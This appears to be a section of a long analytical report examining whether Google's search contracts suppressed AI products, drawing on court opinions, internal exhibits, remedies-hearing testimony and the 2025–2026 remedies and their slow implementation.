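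That left the AI inside search engines. Google had been adding machine learning to its ranking since 2015, when it introduced RankBrain, a system that helps interpret queries that are new to it. Later systems used the same kind of language model that chatbots are built on. Google trained several of these on data from its users and ran them alongside older ranking signals. Mehta found that AI could not yet replace those signals. He also found that scale still mattered, because as of 2024 AI had not removed or much reduced the need for user data in producing good search results.

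According to the liability opinion, Google's contracts kept user data from rivals, which need it to train ranking models. The contracts therefore probably held back machine learning in rival search engines, which is some evidence of suppressed AI innovation if ranking models count as AI products. This reasoning is much weaker for chatbots, which depend less on users' clicks.

In 2024, Mehta discussed one generative AI launch, and he used it as evidence for the plaintiffs. He described the arrival of generative AI in search as "perhaps the clearest example of competition advancing search quality", and cited Google's rush to release Bard before Microsoft's chatbot. The example supports the general claim that Google moves faster when a competitor threatens it. It fits less well with the claim that the contracts suppressed AI, because the threat arrived while they were still in force. A critic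 would have to show that a similar threat would have come earlier without the contracts, and no witness at that trial called generative AI even a near-term threat to search.

### The ad tech opinions

Google lost its other case in federal court in Virginia. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had unlawfully tied its ad exchange, where advertisers bid for space on websites, to its ad server, the software publishers use to manage that space. She also found that Google had entrenched its monopoly partly by "eliminating desirable product features", which is again a finding about making a product worse. The two sides then disagreed about how AI would affect the market. The U.S. Department of Justice quoted Brinkema's view that Google's scale and technical sophistication would "further benefit" its display advertising business, and argued in a brief that advances in AI would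 "likely bolster, not hinder" Google's advantages. Google maintained that AI was already changing competition in ad tech.

On 2 September 2026 Brinkema refused to order Google to sell its ad exchange or to impose any other structural remedy (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) had argued that her findings went "well beyond" those in the search case, since Google had established these monopolies by illegal conduct. She nevertheless thought a sale "neither realistic nor needed" (TechSpot), and was concerned that ad tech was changing too fast for anyone to predict the next three to five years (Digiday). *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech Business* (Montoya, 2026) reports that she thought AI could "threaten the stability and growth" of display ads on the open web. She counted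 this against a breakup, even though she accepted that AI had made less headway in ad tech than in search. Montoya, who thinks the ruling too lenient, objects that Mehta had also expected AI to challenge Google and that the opposite has happened in search so far.

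## Internal documents about AI development

The courts never had to decide why Google had no chatbot on the market before ChatGPT, and their opinions barely discuss it. Emails and presentations from the time could provide more direct evidence. Some of them became public in the search case, mostly as short quotations in court filings. In exhibit numbers, DX marks Google's exhibits from the liability phase, UPX the plaintiffs' exhibits from that phase, and PXR the plaintiffs' exhibits from the remedies phase.

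### The Microsoft email

The best-known document came from Microsoft. On 12 June 2019 Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, emailed Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates about other companies' AI research. Nadella replied the same day and copied in Amy Hood, the chief financial officer. Google submitted the exchange, Nadella and Scott's *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019), as evidence (exhibit DX0680).

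Scott admitted that he had been "highly dismissive" of OpenAI and of Google's two AI labs, DeepMind and Google Brain, while they were competing to build systems that played games. He changed his mind when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft "couldn't easily replicate". His example was BERT, a Google language model whose larger version has 340 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Microsoft had the design but took about six months to train the model because its infrastructure "wasn't up to the task". Google had already had BERT for at least six months when Microsoft started, so by Scott's count it had a year to put the model into products and move on to larger ones.

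He could already see the results in Google's products. Google had just gained 10 percentage points on a measure Microsoft used to compare how well search engines answered questions, and autocomplete in Gmail was "getting scarily good". He wrote that Microsoft had clever people in Bing and in its speech and vision teams, but that the core deep learning groups were "very small" and their ambitions had "been constrained", though he did not say who had constrained them. He judged the company to be "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale".

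Nadella answered that the email explained "why I want us to do this". Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the following month, so "this" was almost certainly that deal, although The Decoder's *Microsoft invested in OpenAI over fears of Google's AI dominance* calls the connection only likely. Confino (2024), in *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, writes that the exchange would "kick-start" Microsoft's AI investment. But Nadella's wording suggests that he already wanted the deal and was glad to have a good argument to show his finance chief.

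People can draw opposite lessons from this. One is that Google's lead benefited the public, because it worried Microsoft, a wealthy rival, enough to fund OpenAI, which released ChatGPT a little over three years later. The other is that Microsoft, a distant second in search, had neglected AI for years and had to buy technology it had failed to develop itself.

Scott's account supports both, since they describe the same events in order. Microsoft neglected large language models, noticed how far ahead Google was, and paid OpenAI to help it catch up. The disagreement is over whether Google's monopoly contributed to this, and the email provides little evidence either way. Scott was worried about Google's lead in models and computing, and Google would presumably have built BERT with or without exclusive defaults. Search profits helped pay for Google's labs, but nobody has shown that the labs depended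 on the extra profit from exclusivity. In the legible passages, Scott blames Microsoft's neglect on his own misjudgement, poor infrastructure and small teams, not on a shortage of search users.

Scott used "ML scale" to mean the capacity to train large machine learning models, not the queries and clicks at issue in the search case. BERT is trained on ordinary text, and OpenAI, which Scott placed among the leaders, had no search engine. A lack of search traffic therefore cannot have kept Microsoft from training such a model.

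Google's search monopoly could still have weakened Microsoft's motive to develop language models. With more users on phones, Bing would have gained more from better answers, and Microsoft might have trained a model like BERT sooner. Parakhin's testimony is consistent with this, but he was talking only about search. Microsoft also sold cloud computing and office software, so it had many other reasons to work on language models.

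Most of the email's four pages are blacked out, including the passage just before Scott's remarks about Microsoft's own teams, so he may have discussed Bing's distribution there. In the readable text, Scott, a senior executive, admits that Microsoft was late. This fits Google's argument that Microsoft had itself to blame, which is presumably why Google offered the email.

### What Google released and what it kept back

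In the 2019 email, Scott also credited BERT-like models with better answers in Google Search, so Google had not left the transformer unused after inventing it in 2017, as is often assumed. It did not, however, release a model that people could talk to. Google presented a conversational model called Meena in January 2020 and a more capable one, LaMDA, in May 2021, but the public could use neither, apart from a small and heavily restricted demonstration of LaMDA in 2022.

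ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Google announced its competitor, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to ordinary users in March, though Judge Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) gives February as the release date. Putting generated answers into Search took longer. Google's engineers worked on this under the codename Magi, described in one internal document (PXR0014) as "the company priority". Google tested a prototype as the Search Generative Experience and introduced it in 2024 as AI Overviews, summaries that appear above the search results.

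Google was quick to use language models in its existing products but slow to release one as a separate product. The replacement effect predicts this pattern, because a model that improves ranking makes Search more valuable, while a chatbot may draw people away from it. But caution about errors predicts it too. A ranking error gives the user a slightly worse list of links, and people can ignore a silly suggestion in Gmail, but a chatbot states its mistakes as facts under Google's name.

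In May 2022 Google's researchers presented Imagen, a system that generates pictures from text, but declined to release it, citing the risks of misuse and social bias. An image generator threatens almost no search advertising revenue, so a wish to protect that revenue probably doesn't explain the decision. This makes it more believable that Google also withheld LaMDA out of caution, although fear of losing ad revenue may have contributed.

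### Why Google held back

No disclosed document shows Google withholding an AI product to protect its search revenue, and none from 2020 to 2022 clearly gives another reason for keeping Meena and LaMDA from the public. Existing explanations come from outside the court record.

Some of the evidence comes from press accounts. In December 2022, reporters learned that Google executives had told staff the company had more to lose from wrong answers than a start-up did. Two of LaMDA's developers had left Google in 2021 to found the chatbot company Character.AI. According to later reports, Google had refused to release their earlier chatbot, citing safety and fairness. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has since said in interviews that the company's chatbot had too many faults to release at the time. These accounts agree, but none of the speakers was under oath, and executives in the middle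 of an antitrust case would rather be seen as prudent than as protecting an advertising monopoly. The explanation that Google held back its chatbot to protect its advertising business came largely from people outside the company, who had not seen the decision made.

What the court record does contain is material on how Google weighed accuracy, cost and revenue once ChatGPT had forced the issue, along with one older finding about direct answers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025) cites these exhibits, among others:

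| Exhibit | Author and date | Content | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| PXR0001 | Google, with findings from 2019 | Users clicked on fewer results when a direct answer appeared at the top of the page | Revenue, indirectly |
| PXR0118 | Sundar Pichai, 2023 | Google was starting to try its Gemini models in Search, with faster responses and better quality | Cost and accuracy |
| PXR0029 | Google, with figures for February 2024 | Google had optimized the model behind an undisclosed share of AI Overviews for factuality | Accuracy |
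| PXR0160 | Rick Osterloh, head of devices, date not given | Running models on phones would relieve Google's "totally backlogged" AI chips and cut costs | Cost |
| PXR0101 | Google, date not given | Supplying search results to Meta's chatbot had probably had a "small overall" impact | Revenue |
| PXR0345 | Google, date not given | An estimate of what supplying Meta's chatbot would do to search revenue, with the conclusion redacted | Revenue |

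Accuracy has the most support. Elizabeth Reid, who runs Google Search, testified that her team had tuned the model behind AI Overviews to be factual, which made it less creative. Early on, Google also gave the Gemini app, formerly Bard, a button that led to related Google searches, to help with hallucinations (false statements made up by the model). Google removed the button and later brought it back, though users hardly ever clicked it. This evidence doesn't explain a decision made in 2021, but it shows that accuracy was a practical problem that required work and led Google to give up features, as well as a concern that executives often mentioned.

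Some evidence also supports cost as an explanation. Osterloh's complaint about backlogged chips is consistent with another exhibit, PXR0025, in which Google staff credited the success of AI Overviews to improvements in "quality, latency, and capacity". A language model's answer takes far more computing than a page of links, and Google would have had to supply answers on an enormous scale. But there is no disclosed estimate of what LaMDA would have cost to run for the public, so nobody outside Google can say whether cost was decisive. The documents mention safety mostly in general phrases about reducing harmful content, and the evidence about reputation comes almost entirely from the press accounts.

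Google did consider revenue later. Sissie Hsiao, who ran the Gemini app, testified that Google tracks the "cannibalization" of Search by chatbots. At the time of the remedies hearing, the app carried no ads, and Google wanted it to send people with shopping questions to Search, where Google could show them ads. This is an example of the replacement effect influencing a product's design, which falls well short of refusing to launch a product. Hsiao herself considered it "a failure of the product" if a user still had to search after asking Gemini.

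By then Google also knew that the threat was smaller than it might have feared. Mehta found that US queries on Google had risen by 1.5% to 2% since AI Overviews appeared, and that chatbots were not yet taking commercial queries from search engines. A manager deciding what to do with LaMDA in 2021 had none of this evidence. The 2019 finding about direct answers would have been available and pointed to fewer clicks, but it concerned clicks on ordinary results rather than ads, and Google kept developing features that answer questions directly.

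The plaintiffs had every reason to use a document showing that Google shelved a chatbot to protect ad revenue, if they had found one. It would have been much stronger evidence than what the U.S. Department of Justice used in its 2024 findings of fact. There, the department supported its argument about Google's weaker incentives with complaints about the size of the search index and about speed, such as the rise in the time Google took to return results from 150 milliseconds in 2011 to 650 in 2020. A document about LaMDA and ad revenue may still exist, since Google made similar calculations for ordinary search. In one document (UPX0891), its finance staff estimated how much annual revenue a small gain in its search quality score would bring.

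But the plaintiffs may never have looked for such a document. The pre-trial record for the liability phase closed before ChatGPT appeared, when few people outside the industry cared about unreleased chatbots. The remedies phase was about what to do next, and most of its AI exhibits date from 2023 or later. Google decided to hold back its conversational models in the years between those two sets of evidence. The absence of a document therefore counts against the revenue explanation, but less than it would if somebody had searched those years thoroughly.

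The lawsuit itself is another possible cause of delay. Bloomberg Law's *How the Google Antitrust Trial Is Already Changing Online Search* (2025) recalls a theory from the Microsoft case, "The trial is the remedy", that a monopolist busy defending itself leaves room for newcomers. Fear of regulators could also have made Google timid after 2020, but the little evidence there is points the other way. In a November 2019 email (UPX0792), a Google employee described plans for "positive innovation-focused moments" ahead of the expected complaint, so at least some people there saw legal trouble as a reason to show off new products.

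### Advertising targets inside Google

In two older exchanges, senior Google executives raised concerns about the company's focus on revenue and growth. In 2018 Prabhakar Raghavan, then responsible for advertising products, resisted a finance executive's demand for a more ambitious revenue plan. He wrote that engineers and product managers wanted to quit because they thought "we pay lip service to the user experience and squeeze out revenue" (UPX0734). In 2019 Ben Gomes, then head of Search, worried that his department was "getting too close to the money" and that "growth is all we are thinking about". He wanted more attention to privacy and to "our innovation narrative" (UPX2044).

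These emails come closest in the record to Google insiders describing innovation lost before ChatGPT. They show that people's attention was split between revenue targets and product quality, and that talented staff left over it. In the passages the U.S. Department of Justice quotes, neither executive named an AI project that had suffered. "Innovation narrative" could also refer more to publicity than to engineering. Gomes's email contrasts oddly with Scott's from the same year. Gomes, the head of Google Search, feared that the company was thinking only about growth, while Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, was "very, very worried" about how fast Google was moving.

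### "Ceding a new ecosystem"

By the remedies hearing, Google itself was expressing worry about AI in internal documents. On 6 May 2025, a Justice Department lawyer showed Reid an internal exhibit on how AI was giving other companies new ways to reach users. *Google executives worried about 'ceding a new ecosystem' to AI search* (Vasant, 2025) quotes its conclusion: "Google should meet users where they are or risk ceding a new ecosystem". Vasant gives no author, date or number for the exhibit, but it is probably PXR0113, from which Mehta quotes a nearly identical plan.

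Google planned to test a version of Google Search embedded in other companies' browsers and apps, including alongside AI chatbots. Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of Search, confirmed this, saying, "We're exploring new entry points, sure." The government wanted to show that Google would use AI to entrench its search monopoly. Judge Amit Mehta drew the milder conclusion that Google had considered using AI products as entry points to Search.

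The exhibit is weak evidence of suppressed innovation, and parts of it help Google. Its staff were worried because rivals could "reach users rapidly", which is hard to reconcile with a market that Google had closed to AI companies. Their answer was to put Search in more places, and in the quoted passages they don't propose holding back a product or blocking someone else's. Competition should make a company pursue users it fears losing. Whether the means are fair depends on the contracts, and Google was by then offering phone makers money to carry Gemini.

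A more troubling Google presentation, from October 2024 (PXR0153), concerns a request from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, for search results to ground its models. Google already sold a grounding service through Vertex AI, part of its cloud business. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Google recognised while considering the request that giving AI competitors access to Search was a threat to itself. On a slide headed "Mitigations", Google promised that the Gemini app would keep getting "much richer" results than Vertex customers. Anthropic would get only what those customers got, "(if not less)".

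Reid testified that the web results were the same for everyone, and that Gemini got extra services, such as Google's database of facts about people, places and things. But Vasant reports that the slide described the quality of the web results offered to Vertex as "lower". On either account, Google planned to give a rival's chatbot worse information than Gemini.

This presentation comes closer than any other disclosed strategy document to showing an intention to limit a competing AI product, and it matches the theory of foreclosure through inputs. But it falls well short of showing that Google suppressed such a product. Claude was already on the market, and no document measures how much worse its answers were without Google's best results. Firms are also usually free to keep their best inputs for themselves. Google's refusal mattered more because of its position in search, which it owed partly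 to unlawful contracts, but the presentation can't show how much those contracts contributed.

Other exhibits concern training data. Google trains Gemini partly on the huge collection of web pages it gathers for Search. One document (PXR0185) describes Common Crawl, the best-known public alternative, as "much smaller". Google also explored training Gemini on anonymized search sessions (PXR0227). These advantages come from running the dominant search engine, but they do not seem to have been decisive, because Judge Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found in 2025 that Google's models had no distinct lead over others in factuality or on other technical benchmarks. An advantage for Google also does not show that anyone else's product was delayed, though it could discourage a rival from trying.

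### How far such documents can be trusted

Lawyers chose all of these exhibits to support their side's case. Google chose an email in which a Microsoft executive blames Microsoft, and the plaintiffs chose slides in which Google's staff sound anxious or possessive. Documents that would provide context, such as a reply to the email or the next month's revised presentation, are often not public. Many exhibits are public only as a phrase or two quoted in a brief by one side's lawyers.

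Press accounts leave out more detail. Confino reports that Microsoft needed about six months to train "one of its AI models", but the model in Scott's email was Google's, and his point was that Microsoft had difficulty copying a known design.

Redactions often hide the figures that matter. In PXR0345, Google's staff worked out how supplying Meta's chatbot would affect search revenue, but their conclusion is redacted. The revenue gain from better search quality is also redacted in UPX0891. Companies have a legitimate interest in hiding such numbers from competitors, but without them outsiders have only qualitative descriptions.

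Even a complete set of internal documents might not show when a missing product would have appeared. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Responsive Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025) comes close to conceding this about a much smaller feature. In September 2023, Apple began letting Safari users choose a separate default search engine for private browsing. Tasneem Chipty, the plaintiffs' economist, thought Apple might have introduced this option sooner without the restrictive contract, but said it was not possible to know. That was a single setting in an existing browser, and the contract was in evidence. The uncertainty is far greater for a chatbot that depended on research, computing costs and public tolerance of mistakes.

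For years, Google's internal chat tool deleted many messages after 24 hours unless an employee chose to save them. Google left that setting in place even for employees whose records it had a duty to preserve for the case. It also taught staff to avoid words that might interest antitrust lawyers. In his liability opinion, Mehta wrote that he was taken aback by how far Google went to avoid leaving a paper trail, and warned that it might be punished next time. He imposed no sanction because the other evidence was enough to decide the case.

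That reasoning works for the search verdict, which the contracts and payments were enough to support, but it doesn't help explain why Google held back its chatbots. Google stopped the automatic deletion in February 2023, the same month it announced Bard, so informal discussions about releasing Meena or LaMDA took place while chats were still being deleted automatically. Some of those chats might have shown a manager worrying about ad revenue, and others might have shown engineers asking for more time to fix false answers, but they can no longer be used as evidence for either explanation.

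## Testimony and contracts on how AI products reach users

Deleted chats can't be recovered, but contracts survive, and lawyers can question witnesses. At the remedies hearing in April and May 2025, Judge Mehta heard from companies that were by then selling AI products. They complained about access to two things Google had, search results for grounding a chatbot's answers and good positions on phones. This evidence can't explain why Google kept LaMDA from the public in 2021, but it is much more useful for judging whether Google held back other companies' products.

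### OpenAI's request for search results

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT at OpenAI, testified that the company asked Google in July 2024 for access to its search results. OpenAI was unhappy with the quality of the results ChatGPT was getting from another supplier. In an email shown in court, OpenAI told Google that access would help it give users a better product. Google refused in August, saying a deal would involve too many competitors. Turley also said OpenAI was still years away from its goal of answering 80% of queries with its own search technology.

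The refusal did not block the product, since OpenAI still added a search feature to ChatGPT that October. But lacking an input that OpenAI wanted put ChatGPT at a disadvantage and may have delayed improvements. Any estimate of how much better its answers would have been is a guess.

Google might have turned OpenAI down even without exclusive contracts, since few firms want to supply a competitor. But the contracts had already kept queries away from Bing and smaller search engines, which probably made their results worse. OpenAI had few other suppliers to choose from, as Mehta identified only two sources of search results in the United States besides Google. These were Microsoft and Brave, which makes a browser and a small search engine. This chain, from contracts to weaker search engines to weaker grounding, is the best link in the case between foreclosure in search and harm to an AI product,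 but it doesn't show how large the harm was.

The court's findings on that last step support different conclusions. Mehta wrote that the size of Google's index gives it "a key competitive advantage" over newer AI companies such as ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI. Witnesses described an "80-20 problem": a company with enough money can, within a few years, build an index that answers 80% of queries, but the rest are rare questions whose answers are on obscure pages. Yet Mehta also found that Gemini, which can draw on Google's index, was not noticeably more factual than its rivals. These findings could both be right if the factuality benchmarks contained few rare questions. Asking the same chatbot a few thousand obscure questions, first with Google's results and then with Bing's, would provide better evidence than any of the testimony did.

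### Placement on phones

Perplexity is a start-up whose chatbot answers questions from web sources. Its chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko, testified that Motorola had wanted to make Perplexity the default assistant on new phones, but that Motorola's contract with Google prevented this. According to Mehta, Motorola instead agreed to preload the Perplexity app, but not on the home screen, and users can't start it by saying a wake word.

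This is the closest example of a blocked AI product from the hearing. But Google's contract only kept the app out of one position on the phone. The app still came preloaded, and anyone could open it. Shevelenko was describing another company's motives, and his own company stood to gain from the remedies. The terms of the deal fit his account, because a phone maker that likes an app enough to preload it doesn't usually hide it. But Motorola may have expected most customers to prefer Google's assistant.

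Google argued that the plaintiffs had found no browser developer, phone maker or carrier that wanted a different default search engine. Shevelenko's testimony was about an assistant, so it doesn't contradict this. It suggests that phone makers were more willing to experiment with AI than with search, and that the old contracts hindered them when they tried.

Peter Fitzgerald, who manages Google's partnerships with device makers, testified that Google began paying Samsung in January 2025 to preinstall the Gemini app. The agreement runs for at least two years and gives Samsung a fixed monthly sum for each device and a share of any advertising revenue from the app. Google made this agreement within months of losing the liability case over very similar payments for search. Mehta also lists an agreement with Motorola to promote Google One AI Premium, a paid subscription, and a marketing agreement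 with Lenovo.

Fitzgerald said phone makers remained free to install other companies' AI products, and that Google had recently written to them to confirm it. The need for a letter suggests that some of them may have been unsure. Branch Metrics' search tool lost some features because of worries about Google contracts, and similar worries could lead a phone maker to turn down a chatbot. Such worries evidently did not deter every phone maker, since Motorola made deals for both Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot.

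Companies commonly pay shops for shelf space, and a new product often needs it. The concern with Gemini is that Google was presumably paying Samsung out of profits from its other businesses, above all search, since the app carried no ads at the time. A start-up bidding for the same place has to spend its investors' money. This puts rivals at a real disadvantage, but the Samsung agreement does not show that any particular rival was kept off Samsung's phones.

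Rivals also reached users in other ways. OpenAI had partnerships with Apple, T-Mobile, Yahoo, DuckDuckGo and Microsoft, and ChatGPT was by far the most used chatbot in the United States even though it was not the default assistant on Android phones. People had heard of ChatGPT and went looking for it, so default placement probably matters less to it than to a search engine. That could change once every phone comes with a decent assistant, because fewer people will then look for another.

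### What Apple's witness said

Apple's Eddy Cue testified near the end of the hearing that Apple has to pick the default that is best for its customers, and "today, that is still Google". He expected Apple to add AI search services to Safari as options, but did not think they were good enough yet to be the default. On this account, their quality would keep them from becoming the default even without a contract.

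Mehta, however, quoted Cue's remark about Google to argue that distributors would probably keep choosing Google even after the court banned exclusivity. The defaults had helped make Google better, so Cue's preference for the better product depended partly on the contracts. This argument applies well to Bing but less well to ChatGPT, whose quality depends mainly on training and computing power. Cue still had a financial interest in protecting Google's payments to Apple.

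Cue also testified at the hearing that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, and he suspected chatbots were the cause. Google responded that its total queries from Apple devices were still growing. Both statements can be true, because people also search in Google's own apps. If Cue was right about the cause, chatbots were reaching users and taking searches away from Google even in Safari, where Google paid more for its default position than anywhere else.

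### Why the judgment covers Gemini

Judge Mehta found the generative AI business "highly competitive". Many companies had entered, they could raise plenty of capital, and they kept overtaking one another in quality. These findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that the search contracts shut AI companies out. The contracts could still have delayed the entry of companies that were competing by 2025, but the judge had no reason to investigate that.

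Mehta also rejected the idea that search data had given Gemini an unfair lead. Google had considered using people's queries and clicks in Gemini's pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, but decided that the benefit was not worth the cost. Evidence that it used such data to tune the models afterwards was "sparse". Mehta therefore refused to make Google share the data it uses to train AI models.

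The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, found this refusal puzzling in its Tech Policy Press commentary *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect*. Mehta had said that AI Overviews might have strengthened Google's position in search, yet he opened up the data behind the ordinary links but not the data behind the AI summaries. The institute has a point about consistency, but it offers no evidence that user data made the summaries good.

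Google argued that the judgment should not cover AI products because they lay outside the markets in the case and had nothing to do with the contracts that the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had condemned. The judge answered that chatbots and search engines meet many of the same needs for information, and that Google itself was merging the two by adding AI Overviews and then AI Mode, a chatbot-like way of searching, to its search engine. The judge also reasoned that if the order covered only search, Google could use the same methods to secure whatever people use next. Courts may look ahead in this way once they have found a violation, and the judge cited an earlier remedies ruling against Microsoft in which a court had done so.

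In its own proposal, Google had already offered to stop requiring phone makers to take Gemini as a condition of getting its app store. The remaining dispute was mostly about how far the order should reach. The plaintiffs' definition of an AI product would have covered the AI features of Gmail and Google Photos. In December 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia limited the term to products whose principal functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics.

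In the same opinion, Mehta explained that when the evidence left him in doubt about a remedy, he deferred to the plaintiffs, as the law requires after a violation. Gemini's inclusion in the judgment is therefore a precaution, not a finding that Google had already suppressed AI products.

### The remedies as predictions

A judge who writes an order to restore competition has to predict what companies will do once it takes effect. Judge Mehta accepted the restrictions Google offered to place on its contracts as a good start, then added weaker versions of several of the plaintiffs' proposals.

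| Measure | What the plaintiffs wanted | What the judge ordered | The forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | A ban on nearly all payments for search placement | No exclusivity or bundling, and paid placement for one year at a time | Rivals can compete for a place every year |
| Web index data | Regular updates, with signals of page quality and popularity | One copy, without those signals | Rivals build good indexes sooner |
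| User data | Regular updates, including data used to train AI models | Two sets of search data, shared at least twice | Rivals get better at rare queries |
| Search results | Ten years' supply at marginal cost | Five years' supply at commercial prices, for up to 40% of a rival's queries in the first year | Rivals can offer good results while they build their own |

The most important decision was on Google's payments, which Judge Mehta reluctantly declined to ban. Neeva's Sridhar Ramaswamy had testified that the payments "basically freeze the ecosystem in place". Mehta agreed that a ban could change this and might even bring Apple into search. But he expected phone makers and browser developers either to keep Google as the default for nothing, which would save Google tens of billions of dollars a year on Apple alone, or to accept less money from a worse search engine and annoy their customers.

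Losing the payments would leave the partners with less to spend on their own products. Cue said it "just lets [Apple] do less". A remedy meant to encourage innovation in search could therefore reduce some innovation in phones and browsers. The judge admitted that he could not predict this with certainty, but he thought the risk was too large to take.

Judge Mehta wrote that Google's continued payments were easier to accept in 2025 than at the end of the liability trial, because so much capital had since gone to AI companies that could challenge Google in search. He hoped that Google would not outbid them if they built something better, and said he might reconsider a ban on the payments if competition did not recover. Whether he was right depends on the next few rounds of contracts.

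The order on the index gives rivals a list of the web pages Google knows about, with the date it first saw each page, the date it last visited, a spam score and the type of device. Rivals still have to fetch and process the pages themselves. Tech Policy Press argues that deciding which pages deserve another visit, and how soon, is harder than getting their addresses. Google knows this largely from its users. Mehta thought that rivals could work it out from the date of the last visit. But if Google last visited a page yesterday, it may go there every hour or once a year, and rivals can't tell which from a single copy of the list, though a second copy would help a good deal.

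The user data should be more useful. In a sample of 3.7 million phrases that people typed into Google or Bing in one week, 93% were typed only into Google. A rival with Google's logs would learn what people want from those searches and which results they click. But the logs become outdated. Google says that 15% of each day's queries are entirely new, according to Tech Policy Press, and the order guarantees only two deliveries of the data.

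For chatbots, the most telling part of the ruling is that it leaves out FastSearch, a quicker, rougher form of search that Google uses for grounding and supplies to Vertex customers. The plaintiffs asked for access to it, but Mehta refused because its results would not help rival search engines. He also pointed out that nobody had asked him to stop Google from turning rivals away from Vertex. A company like OpenAI can apply for ordinary search results under the judgment, but how freely it may feed them to a language model will depend on the licence. Although the court heard that Google had denied a chatbot good grounding, its order does more for people building search engines. That is defensible in a case about search, but it limits what the remedies can do for AI.

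### Would sharing make Google innovate less?

Kevin Murphy, an economist testifying for Google, warned that the plaintiffs' plan would lead Google to improve its search engine less, because having to give data to rivals for up to ten years would keep it from capturing all the returns from its improvements. Tasneem Chipty, testifying for the plaintiffs, expected Google to improve its search engine faster to stay ahead of stronger rivals, even if it then had to disclose part of what it had done. She accepted that rivals might be tempted to rely on Google's work, but thought they would still invest in order to stand out and win distribution.

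The two economists focused on different parts of Google's incentive to innovate. Google's reward for an improvement is the difference between what it earns with the improvement and what it earns without it. Suppose those figures are 115 and 100, and the improvement costs 10. Google gains 5, so it makes the improvement. Murphy argued that copying lowers the first figure. If it falls to 108, Google would lose 2, so it drops the project. Chipty argued that stronger rivals also lower the second figure, because Google loses users if it doesn't improve. If the second figure falls to 90 while the first stays at 108, Google gains 8 from the project, more than the 5 it gained before any sharing.

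Which figure falls further depends on what Google hands over. New ranking methods would be easy to copy and expensive to invent, so Murphy would probably be right about those. Logs of what people typed and clicked are largely a by-product of having users. Mehta's order roughly follows this distinction. He excluded algorithms and ranking signals and reduced how often Google has to share. He took Murphy's concern seriously because the D.C. Circuit had rejected wider disclosure in the Microsoft litigation partly for the same reason, but he concluded that the narrower order would not reduce Google's incentive to innovate.

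That may be true, but narrowing the order weakens the effect Chipty described, because Google has less to fear from rivals that receive less data. The judge reasoned that Google must keep investing in search whatever he ordered, because search ads are its main source of revenue and the "GenAI arms race" leaves it no choice. This reasoning counts against Murphy's argument, but it also implies that Google already faced much of the pressure from AI companies that Chipty wanted the data to create. Both economists relied mainly on theory, so data on Google's effort before and after the first transfers will be useful.

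### Brave's objection

The plaintiffs' plan called for making Google sell search results at marginal cost, the extra cost of answering one more query. Brave, a company the plan was supposed to help, objected to this in a brief to the court. Brave is the only US company apart from Google and Microsoft that can answer every search from its own index.

The remedy was meant to produce new search engines, but Brave argued that if Google sold its results at marginal cost, the market would fill with "white label" search engines, which put their own name on Google's results and have no reason to build anything. Brave also sells search results to other companies. No independent index could match Google's marginal cost and still pay for its crawlers, so Brave would lose customers and have less to spend on its index, which could ruin it.

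Mehta found this argument compelling and ordered Google to sell at commercial prices, on terms no worse than it offers anyone else. He also wanted rivals to buy fewer results over time, so that they would have to produce their own. Brave sells search results and benefits from high prices, but its argument is sound regardless of its motives. It also applies directly to AI, because companies that sell search results are the alternative to Google for anyone grounding a chatbot. Cheap results from Google would help those chatbots at first but might later leave them with no other supplier.

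The compromise disadvantages small newcomers. A start-up has to show a serious plan to compete before it can buy at all, and the right to buy at commercial prices is of little use to one that can't afford them.

### Since the judgment

The limits on Google's contracts took effect on 3 February 2026, and later that month Google told the plaintiffs that it believed it was complying. The other remedies have moved slowly. A rival can receive data or search results only as a qualified competitor, so it must meet security standards, accept audits, pose no risk to national security and show a plan to invest and compete. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia also required competitors to renew their qualification every year, because Google feared that companies would take the data and abandon their plans. Judge Mehta remarked that Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI would have no difficulty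 renewing, so he evidently expects an AI company to benefit.

A five-member technical committee, which Google pays for, helps the plaintiffs decide who qualifies. The two sides argued about almost everything when setting it up. In February the plaintiffs wanted full-time members paid like senior Silicon Valley executives, while Google wanted part-time members with pay closer to that of expert witnesses, according to PYMNTS. The first three members started work in earnest on 30 March.

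In early May, the procedures for certifying rivals did not yet exist, although companies had been asking how to apply. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), rivals were expected to begin receiving data and search results in late autumn 2026 or early winter 2027 "at the earliest". The user data will probably come later, because Google has six months to put privacy safeguards in place after the plaintiffs choose them, and the committee had not yet requested the information it needed for that choice.

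The disputes continued over the summer. One was whether Google's outside lawyers could read applicants' plans to compete with Google, which an AI start-up might well prefer to keep private. May (2026) reported in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee* that Mehta thought Google deserved more information about the committee. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026) shows that on 30 July the two sides were still discussing who would cover the staff's legal risks and where staff could work afterwards. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has also complained that the plaintiffs' proposed measures go beyond what the judge ordered.

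So even on the plaintiffs' own timetable, data sharing could only just have begun, and it is too early to look for new products based on it. The contract limits have been in force for ten months, long enough for some partners to renegotiate but a short time to develop a phone around a different assistant. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, argues that the remedies could succeed even if Google remains the market leader. That is the right way to judge their effect on innovation, since a rival can launch something new without taking much of Google's market share.

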